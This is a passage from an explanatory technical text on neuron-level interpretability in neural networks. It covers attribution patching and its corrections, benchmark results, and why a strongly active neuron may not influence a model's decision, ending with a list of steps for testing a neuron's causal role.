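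In a transformer, residual connections let information bypass each layer's neurons, so one layer's neurons account only for the part of the output that passes through those neurons. Summing scores across layers counts some effects twice, because an early neuron's score includes its effects through later neurons. Ranking neurons from different layers together is fine, since each score estimates the effect of changing one neuron, but the top of the list may contain both a neuron and the later neuron that passes on its signal.

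As with input features, the sum of neurons' scores within a layer predicts the effect of zeroing those neurons together only if their separate effects add up. With the extra ReLU, zeroing h_1 lowers the output by 3 and zeroing h_2 lowers it by 2, but zeroing both lowers it by 3.

### One backward pass for every neuron

Backpropagation computes the gradients of the hidden neurons on its way to the input, so scoring all of them takes hardly any more computation than scoring the input. Patching takes a separate forward pass for each neuron. Kramár and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, because its activation differs there. They count 2.7 billion such units in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass.

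Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both methods on Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Estimating the effects of a layer's neurons took about 0.3 seconds, and measuring them took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. A common compromise is to estimate every effect and then measure only those with the largest estimates.

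Kramár and colleagues trace the use of this idea in explaining language models to earlier work on pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing the parts that matter least. Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017 used the same first-order Taylor approximation to choose what to remove. Neel Nanda later proposed the approximation as a substitute for activation patching and named it attribution patching.

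### Predicting ablation in a digit classifier

In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well neuron scores predicted the effect of ablation in a network that classified MNIST digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they chose the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on an all-black image. They reset all of these neurons to those values at once and measured the change in the top class's logit, after subtracting the average logit. The error was the absolute difference between this change and the change that the summed scores predicted.

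| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference from the black image | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Integrated Gradients for neurons, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The first row is attribution patching with the black image as the contrasting input. It took 14 seconds instead of the 564 for Integrated Gradients, and its errors were nearly identical, which suggests that the gradient hardly changed between the black image and the digit. Much of the remaining error probably came from interactions between neurons. DeepLIFT's default settings, which use the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers, cut the error in the second layer by 43%.

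Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this tie and advise against using the plain product in most cases because saturation can make it fail.

### Inaccurate estimates can still find the right circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for most of its performance on a particular task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, look for circuits by using attribution patching to score every edge, a connection that carries one component's output into another. They then rank the edges by the size of their scores and keep the highest.

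On a task of completing documentation for Python functions, they compared the estimates with the effects of patching each edge. A straight line fitted the points poorly, explaining 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice the real effects. As the edges they examined most closely moved towards their contrasting values, the output changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial gradient exaggerated the total change.

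Yet the rankings recovered known circuits well. Syed and colleagues compared the rankings with circuits that earlier researchers had found for three tasks. On two tasks, the gradient method separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time. On the third, one version of ACDC did better.

These results are compatible because R² depends on the sizes of the estimates, while circuit recovery depends only on which edges rank above the cut-off. Suppose six edges have true effects of 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimates are 3, 2, 6, 0, 0 and 0. Overestimating the third edge lowers R² to 0.28, but the top three edges are still the right ones. If we kept only one edge, we would keep the wrong one. The R² test also compares the estimates with measured effects, while the circuit test compares them with circuits found by people, which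 Syed and colleagues point out are imperfect. Running ACDC on the edges that survived the first ranking improved the result on the documentation task.

The choice of output can make the method fail completely. The ACDC paper recommended using the KL divergence as the output, which measures how far patching has moved the model's predictions from the original ones. This divergence is zero before any patching and can't be negative, so the original run is a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the difference between two logits.

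### Why important components can go missing

If attribution patching gives an unimportant component a high score, measuring the component's effect soon reveals the mistake. A low score for an important component is worse, because nobody is likely to measure that component's effect. Kramár and colleagues looked for these false negatives in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two main causes.

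**Saturated attention.** When an attention weight is close to 1, a small change to the key or query barely changes the weight, but replacing the whole key or query can change it a lot.

Suppose a token attends to two others with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and their values are 4 and 0, so the output is 3.96. Patching the first token's key lowers its query-key product by 6. The slope of the first token's weight with respect to that product is 0.99·0.01 = 0.0099, so the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 4·0.0099·6 = 0.24. The weight actually drops to 0.20, and the output falls by 3.17.

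Their correction recomputes the attention weights with the patched key or query, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. This gives the correct fall of 3.17 in this example because the output is linear in the attention weights. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two more forward passes.

The gradient-based estimate can be badly wrong when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect, which comes from changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the real effect, and the component ranks lower than it should.

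The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the network has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other nine gives 0.1, so the result is (10 + 0 + 0.9)/10 = 1.09. This is close to the true value of 1 only by luck, but the component is no longer near the bottom of the list.

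For two of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most in the largest Pythia model, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so GradDrop must have helped there for a different reason, perhaps because indirect paths cancelled each other.

Kramár and colleagues call the method with both corrections AtP\*. They compared methods by how many forward passes each needed to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in groups, and the corrections generally improved it. For attention components, most of the gain came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. For neurons scored over many prompts, they recommend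 the plain method.

### Limiting what the ranking could have missed

Neither correction guarantees that the list is complete. Kramár and colleagues therefore estimate how large an effect could have been missed among the lower-ranked components.

One method patches many random groups of components and records the change in the output for each group. A component's estimated effect is the average change for groups that include it minus the average change for groups that don't. If groups with a certain neuron change the output by 0.52 on average and groups without it by 0.50, the neuron's own effect is about 0.02. Each forward pass provides evidence about every component, so this takes much less compute than patching them individually.

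A statistical test turns these averages into an upper limit, which might be that, with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than 0.05. More random groups give a tighter limit. The test assumes that the components' effects roughly add up and that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed, so strong interactions could make the limit wrong.

### Measuring the error and correcting it

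In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) find that most of the error in these estimates comes from the layers after the patched component, as in the example with the extra ReLU. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature that caused the error, and using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates made them far worse.

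Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in an activation, the estimate becomes

f′·δ + ½·f″·δ²,

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. In the earlier example of x² at x = 3, the second term is ½·2·9 = 9, which corrects the first-order estimate of −18 to the true change of −9. A component with many numbers, such as an attention head, has a matrix of second derivatives, but software can compute the term it needs with a second backward pass, without building the matrix.

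A second term that is large relative to the first also suggests that the estimate may be inaccurate. Here the ratio is 9/18 = 0.5. On Pythia 410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. This check requires a smooth network. In the example with the extra ReLU, the second derivative is zero, so the ratio is zero even though h_1's score is twice the real effect.

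The next table shows the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the name task, the model has to give the right person in a sentence about two people, and in the year task, it has to give a later year than the one in the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With the second term | Second term, in five steps |
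|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The plain estimate's accuracy depends heavily on the model and task. Adding the second term usually improves it, but on the name task with Pythia 410M, the change in activation was so large that a single correction overshot. Splitting the change into five smaller steps fixed this.

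The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activations still left an error of 63.9% on Pythia 410M. The exact average gradient, multiplied by the change in activation, would equal the true effect, so either the output changes very abruptly between those points or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

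### Single neurons and larger components

The estimate is usually better for single neurons than for larger parts of a network. Changing one neuron moves the later layers only slightly, so their response is nearly linear. For neurons in three layers of Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues found that the errors of plain attribution patching added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects, depending on the task. Zhang and Wang report a 60.8% error for the same model's five most important components on a factual task. The two studies used different error measures and different contrasting inputs, so component size doesn't explain the whole gap. But Zhang and Wang found that their second term improved the estimates for neurons by only 2% to 7% when they used activations from after the nonlinearity, which suggests that there was little curvature to correct.

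The errors for different neurons also tend to have the same sign on a given prompt. Zhang and colleagues use this to correct thousands of estimates with few measurements. They measure the actual effects of 64 neurons, chosen from across the range of scores, and take the median error. If the estimates in this sample are typically 0.01 too low, they add 0.01 to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. They also measure the 192 neurons with the largest remaining scores. On the factual task, this lowered the error from 1.8% to 1.2%, while using the same time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons lowered it to 1.7%. The sample has to be representative, because using the median error of the highest-scoring neurons instead usually made the results worse.

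A plain gradient can be useless for estimating the effect of a whole layer's output. In GPT-2 Large, *RelP* found a correlation of 0.006 between attribution patching and activation patching for the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that contain its ordinary neurons. RelP's propagation rules raised the correlation to 0.956.

Normalisation caused much trouble for input scores, but it can't be the only cause of attribution patching's errors in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) patched the residual stream in the ordinary model and in a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the version without LayerNorm. RelP changes how several operations are treated at once, so we can't tell from its success which change mattered most.

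The method's accuracy can also differ sharply between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instruction, but the measured effect was negative. Measuring a sample of effects is therefore worthwhile for each new model.

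### Benchmarks and the search for task neurons

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared test for such methods that covers four tasks and five models. In one part, each method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes, built from the top of the ranking, reproduce the model's behaviour. The best results came from attribution methods, including attribution patching, and from methods that learn by optimisation which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition using the benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions.

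The benchmark tests components together, so a method can do well on it even if its individual scores are inaccurate. GIM, the method described earlier that makes attention more even during the backward pass, is designed to find good circuits, but Zhang and Wang found that it predicted the effects of individual components significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

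The benchmark also gives evidence on whether neurons are the right units to score. Many researchers prefer the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. In the part of the benchmark about locating where a model stores a particular variable, Mueller and colleagues found these features no better than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be small even when neurons are the units. It scores neurons with RelP's rules instead of the plain gradient.

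*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used attribution patching on a much larger scale to study whether language models use different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The study tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, one pair is "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is".

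To score each neuron, they subtracted its activation on the second prompt from its activation on the first, then multiplied the result by the gradient of the logit difference between the two answers. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to "keys" and "key" and influences the choice of verb. They computed this score at the last token of the prompt, summed it over all the pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

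The selected sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the scores only approximate the neurons' causal role, so they also intervened. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with those from the contrasting prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they weren't.

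This is good evidence that the scores picked out groups of neurons that matter for a kind of task. It doesn't confirm the score of any single neuron in a group of more than a thousand, and it can't reveal important neurons that the ranking missed. The ranking can miss a neuron that helps on half the pairs and hurts on the other half, because summing over pairs may leave its score near zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value for each pair before averaging, but their scores then don't show whether a neuron helped or hurt.

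## Why a strongly active neuron may have no influence on the decision

A neuron can be strongly active whenever a model processes text about Paris and still not cause the model to answer "Paris". Its activation depends only on the input and the weights before the neuron, so it doesn't show how later layers use that activation to compute the output. Many explanations of neural networks still rely on activations alone, which are easy to record. Activation × gradient also accounts for the later layers, because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron's activation.

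*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) makes a similar distinction between methods for studying neurons in language models. Some methods match activations to a concept, such as words ending in "-ed", or train a classifier to predict the concept from the activations. These find neurons that carry information about the concept, but don't show whether the model's predictions depend on those neurons. Ablation and attribution find neurons that affect a prediction, but don't show which concept the neurons represent. The claim "this neuron fires on X, so it makes the model decide X" requires both kinds of evidence.

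### Active neurons that the output ignores

In the running example, the hidden neurons h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) and h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) feed the output f = 2·h_1 + h_2. If we add a third neuron, h_3 = ReLU(x_1), with an outgoing weight of zero, the output for the same input (3, 1) is still 8.

| Neuron | Activation | Outgoing weight | Activation × gradient | Fall in output after setting it to zero |
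|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| h_2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h_3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third neuron is as active as the first and more active than the second, but it has no effect on the output. Its activation does not depend on its outgoing weight, so it would be just as active if that weight were 100.

Outgoing weights of exactly zero are rare in trained networks, but a neuron with large outgoing weights can also leave a decision unchanged. Suppose h_3 fed both logits of a two-class model with a weight of 5. It would raise both logits by 15 and leave the probabilities unchanged. Activation × gradient would give h_3 a score of 15 for either logit and 0 for their difference, so the score depends on the choice of output, just as it did for input features.

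*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have a large output but little effect on the model's predictions. Five of them become active together on about 11% of tokens, often fragments of words. On those tokens they supplied 54%, by size, of the output that Balogh attributes to this mode of the layer. Yet setting all five to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 0.2%. Ten other neurons supplied 23% of the output, and zeroing them raised perplexity by 1.3%.

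The five neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and", which Balogh argues the rest of the model already favours. The small average combines larger effects in opposite directions. Zeroing the five neurons raised perplexity by 2.4% in contexts that were unusual by Balogh's measure and lowered it by 0.4% in ordinary ones.

A neuron can also affect the output without explaining why the model gave one answer instead of another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same 12 neurons for every dataset and at many token positions. The paper removes these neurons by hand because they are always active. A neuron that always outputs 5 and has a gradient of 2 gets a score of 10 on every prompt, much like a bias. Comparing its activation with that on a contrasting prompt gives (5 − 5)·2 = 0, which is correct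 because the neuron doesn't explain why the two prompts led to different outputs.

### Activations have no fixed unit

Ranking neurons by activation also assumes that an activation of 20 means more than an activation of 3. To see why it may not, multiply the incoming weights of h_2 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

h_2 = ReLU(10·x_1 − 10·x_2)

f = 2·h_1 + 0.1·h_2

At (3, 1), the activation of h_2 rises from 2 to 20, but the output is still 6 + 0.1·20 = 8, and the network computes the same function on every input. The neuron h_2 was less active than h_1 before the change and is now nearly seven times as active. Its score is still 20·0.1 = 2 because the tenfold increase in activation cancels the tenfold decrease in gradient, just as the factors cancel in Input × Gradient when the units of an input change.

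This rescaling works exactly for a ReLU because multiplying its total input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In the gated layers of many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which comes straight from a linear layer. Multiplying that linear layer's weights by 10 therefore also multiplies the activation by 10. Multiplying them by −1 and flipping the sign of the outgoing weights changes the sign of the activation without changing the model's output. A strongly negative activation in such a model can therefore matter as much as a strongly positive one.

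A common remedy is to standardise each neuron's activations over ordinary text. This removes the arbitrary unit, so a value of 4 means the neuron is far more active than usual. But the standardised value doesn't reflect the weights after the neuron, so h_3 would still look highly active on any input with an unusually large x_1.

### Neurons that track a feature other neurons use

A neuron's activation can be correlated with the output without affecting it, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it because both respond to air pressure. If x_2 stays at 1 and x_1 takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, then h_3 takes the same four values and the output goes from 2 to 5, 8 and 11. h_3 and the output are perfectly correlated because both depend on x_1, but the output doesn't depend on h_3 at all, since x_1 affects it through h_1 and h_2.

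Collecting more inputs of this kind would only make the correlation look more convincing. A classifier trained on the hidden neurons could also recover x_1 perfectly from h_3 alone.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that carry information about a grammatical property are the ones a model uses. They studied properties such as number, gender and tense in nine languages and three layers of the multilingual language model M-BERT, for a total of 156 combinations of language, property and layer. They counted each of the 768 numbers that a layer uses to represent a word as a neuron.

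Antverg and Belinkov ranked the neurons in three ways. Two rankings came from classifiers trained to predict a property of words, such as whether they are singular or plural. The third compared each neuron's average activation between, for example, singular and plural words, and put the neurons with the largest differences first. They then tested each ranking in two ways, by predicting the property from the top neurons and by altering those neurons to see whether that property changed in the model's own word predictions.

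The two tests favoured different rankings. The simple comparison of averages was not the best at predicting the property, but it was the best of the three rankings at selecting neurons the model used. The neurons that carry information only partly overlapped with the neurons the model uses. Since the comparison of averages relies only on activations, activation differences can be a good source of candidates, even though they don't prove influence.

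The study also shows why a classifier's accuracy is poor evidence about particular neurons. In about half of the 156 combinations, one classifier given neurons in random or reverse order eventually did better than the other given its own best neurons first. This was partly because one of them tended to memorise which words went with which label.

In GPT-2 Small, Balogh found that when one of the five neurons described earlier is strongly active, the other four nearly always are too, so its activation reliably indicates how the layer is operating. But setting that neuron to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%.

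### Neurons that respond to several things

Even a neuron that does affect the output may not represent what its label suggests. In the running example, h_1 has an activation of 3 at (3, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Someone who had seen only inputs with a large x_1 might call it an x_1 neuron and misread its activation at (0, 4), where x_1 is zero.

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They treated each channel of ResNet-50 (one filter applied across the whole image) as a neuron. They zeroed the neurons one at a time and measured how much this changed the accuracy and the loss on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they then sorted the photographs from highest to lowest activation and added up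 the sizes of its effects in that order.

| Photographs with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

The top 100 photographs had about seven times the effect of an average set of 100, so they are a sensible place to start. But a label based on them leaves out 98.5% of the neuron's total effect, and one published labelling method uses only the top 15. In the last block of layers, the top 10% of photographs accounted for 39% of the effect, compared with 12% in the first layer.

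The photographs that activate a neuron less strongly can show something quite different from those that activate it most. One neuron in the last block activated most strongly on pictures of snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. An analyst who had labelled it a snow neuron would attribute its activation on a photograph of a dog to snow that isn't in the picture. Another neuron in the same block responded to birds throughout its activation range, with different kinds of birds at different levels, so the label "bird" suits it reasonably well.

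*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives examples from Llama 3.1 8B in which the sign matters as well. One neuron is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Bagby and Nimer" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Another is strongly linked to sums that end in 7, but its automatic description refers to years in texts about American presidents. The description has some basis, since its examples are years ending in 7, but a reader wouldn't guess from it that the neuron plays a part in addition.

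### The same computation on different axes

The scores also depend on which numbers count as the neurons. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, a = 3 and b = 2, and the output is 2·a + b = 8. Their scores are 6 and 2. The layer could instead pass on their sum and difference, p = a + b = 5 and q = a − b = 1. The output would then be 1.5·p + 0.5·q, which is also 8, but the scores would be 7.5 and 0.5. Both versions compute the same output from the same information, but the second gives nearly all the credit to one number.

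This freedom exists where only linear operations surround the activations, since neighbouring weights can absorb the change. The residual stream of a transformer comes close to this case. There is less freedom after a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each number separately, and mixing two weighted sums before it would change the function. Researchers therefore say that such activations have a privileged basis.

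A network can divide the same work among its neurons in different ways. If we replace h_1 with four identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5 instead of 2, the output stays at 8, but each copy scores only 3·0.5 = 1.5. A ranking of single neurons would now put h_2 first, with a score of 2, even though the four copies together still contribute 6.

The choice of axes makes a large difference in practice. On a test of subject-verb agreement, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared circuits made from neuron activations with circuits made from the same layers' outputs, which a linear map computes from those activations. The circuits made from outputs had to be about 100 times as large to reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. The paper suggests that activations work better because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, while nothing ties a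 meaning to a particular output number. A finding that "no small group of neurons matters" may therefore depend on the choice of axes.

### Are selective neurons more important?

These failures are possible in principle, but they would matter little if strongly selective neurons usually had a large effect. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured a neuron's selectivity by comparing its average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average on all other classes, μ_other:

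selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

A neuron that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Selectivity ranges from 0, for a neuron equally active on all classes, to 1, for a neuron active on only one. Multiplying all the activations by 10 doesn't change it. But selectivity uses only activations, so a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero could still have a selectivity of 1.

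Morcos and colleagues then set each neuron to zero and measured how much the loss on test images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no relationship with the increase in loss (rank correlation 0.095). In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, removing more selective neurons tended to increase the loss less (rank correlation −0.428). Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, selective neurons were no more important than others.

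Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading. They limited this conclusion to selectivity for classes, such as dogs, and hadn't tested selectivity for features, such as fur or wheels. A neuron with a little information about every class would get a low class selectivity index.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one neuron barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but argued that the average is the wrong measure. Removing a neuron that was selective for beds made the model much worse at recognising classes related to beds. With 1,000 equally common classes, a fall from 80% to 40% on one class lowers the average by only 0.04 points, which is easy to overlook. Someone who claims that a neuron makes the model recognise beds should test it on beds. This objection considerably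 weakens the general conclusion of Morcos and colleagues, but it doesn't justify inferring cause from activation, because it took an ablation to show that the bed neuron mattered.

Later work examined whether networks need selective neurons. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a neuron from a trained network can't settle this, and that redundancy between neurons can make the result misleading. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for class selectivity to the training objective. They found that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. But an ordinary network may still depend on a selective neuron, even if different training would have produced an equally good network without one.

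How much a single neuron matters also depends on training. Morcos and colleagues found that networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster, as neurons were removed, than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also lost less accuracy when neurons were removed than the five that did worst.

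### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The most direct comparison between activation and influence comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), in which Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for neurons in BERT that express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave BERT several prompts for each fact with the answer left blank, and scored each neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. They computed the score with Integrated Gradients, varying one neuron at a time from zero to its actual activation in 20 steps. For each fact, they kept the neurons that scored highly on most of its prompts, about four on average.

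They also repeated the procedure with the activation itself as the score, which again left about four neurons per fact. With everything else held equal, this tests whether a neuron's high activation is evidence that it has a causal effect.

| Measurement | Neurons chosen by score | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation on prompts that express the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
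| Average activation on random prompts | −0.018 | 2.244 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability after zeroing them | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling their activations | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The neurons chosen by activation were five times as active but had about a twentieth of the effect when removed. They were also nearly as active on random prompts, so most of their activation was unrelated to the fact. Standardising the activations would probably have excluded many of them.

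Dai and colleagues called the neurons in the first column "knowledge neurons" and suggested that facts are stored there. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) accept that such neurons affect the output but dispute the name. They applied the same search to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for the singular "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". The search located grammatical number about as sharply as it located facts, and in the same upper layers.

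Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "both" and "several", but also of "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold patterns of which words occur together, not rules of grammar or pieces of knowledge.

The effect also rarely changed the model's choice. In the four grammar tests that Niu and colleagues report, zeroing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong forms. For facts, they cite a separate evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons successfully changed the answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These results are compatible with those of Dai and colleagues. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8, a relative drop of 29% leaves it at 0.57, which is still higher than the probability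 of any other answer. A neuron can thus affect an answer's probability without determining whether the model gives that answer.

Balogh repeated the search in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found many of the same neurons for nearly every one of 20 factual prompts, whatever the fact. Zeroing the top 20 neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that in this layer the method finds neurons that regulate the output in general, and that the facts come from earlier attention layers.

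Dai and colleagues define the score by varying one neuron at a time, so by completeness, the exact score equals the fall in probability from zeroing that neuron. Zeroing a single neuron with a positive score must therefore lower the probability. Zeroing 20 such neurons together can still raise it if they interact. A ranking by size alone could also include neurons with negative scores, and zeroing any one of those raises the probability. Balogh's result is good evidence against describing these neurons as a store of facts, but it doesn't show that their individual scores are wrong.

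### Single neurons that do change the answer

Some neurons that researchers find by their activation do strongly influence the decision. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons tied to 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and standardised every activation against 399 general prompts. For each subject, they chose the neuron with the strongest and most consistent activation, without using gradients.

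The researchers then multiplied the chosen neuron's activation by a negative number and asked the model about the subject. At a factor of −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. In this kind of test, 131 of the 200 neurons disrupted recall of their own subject without disrupting the model in general.

In a second experiment, they replaced the subject's name in a question with "X", gave the model an average representation of a subject at that position, and set the chosen neuron to a value typical of the missing subject. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time. When they used another subject's neuron, this happened 1.8% of the time.

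These results are the strongest evidence for inferring influence from activation, but the tests favor finding influence. Multiplying an activation by −3 changes it four times as much as setting it to zero. In the running example, it would change h_2 from 2 to −6 and lower the output by 8, whereas zeroing h_2 lowers it by only 2. In the second experiment, Yona and colleagues also chose the strength of the change separately for each subject, using multiples of up to 200, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look better than they should.

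The success of the same search for active neurons also depended heavily on the model. In OLMo, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OpenLLaMA, only 33 to 40 of the 200 neurons passed the first test, or at most one in five, compared with about two in three in the other model. For Llama and Mistral, only 5 of the 40 that passed could also restore knowledge about their subject.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron was the top choice for both Troy and Helen of Troy. Its activation was strong and consistent for both, but it passed the test for the city and failed it for the woman. Strong activation therefore doesn't establish that a neuron influences the decision. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid also share a top neuron, which passed for both, so "the Madrid neuron" would be too narrow a name for it.

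*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Transluce and Stanford University, gives broader evidence about single neurons. On subject-verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B behaved almost the same when the researchers kept about 200 neurons active and set all the others to their average activations. Removing only those 200 neurons almost eliminated the behaviour. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

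The researchers also found a single neuron that plays a clear role in questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Its automatically generated description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from Austin to Texas) in most of the 50 questions they tested.

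This evidence shows that individual neurons can be useful units of explanation, but it doesn't support inferring influence from activation. The researchers chose the neurons by their RelP scores, which use gradients, and then changed their activations to test whether they influenced the answer. The test was necessary because a high score did not guarantee the expected effect. For the Dallas question, they sorted 23 high-scoring neurons into six groups by meaning. Changing five of the groups altered the model's top answer as expected, but changing the sixth, whose descriptions fitted the idea of a state, left it unchanged.

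## Testing a neuron's causal role by changing its activation

To find out whether a neuron caused an answer, someone has to change its activation, rerun the later layers and see whether the answer changes. A single run is quick but can mislead. The result depends on what replaces the activation, how the other neurons respond, and whether other neurons could have produced the same answer. A claim such as "neuron N caused this answer" therefore needs a series of tests:

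1. State the claim, and name a contrasting input that leads to a different answer.
2. Use attribution scores to choose which neurons to test.
3. Replace the neuron's activation with zero, with its mean and with its values on other inputs.
4. Put the neuron's original activation into a run on the contrasting input.
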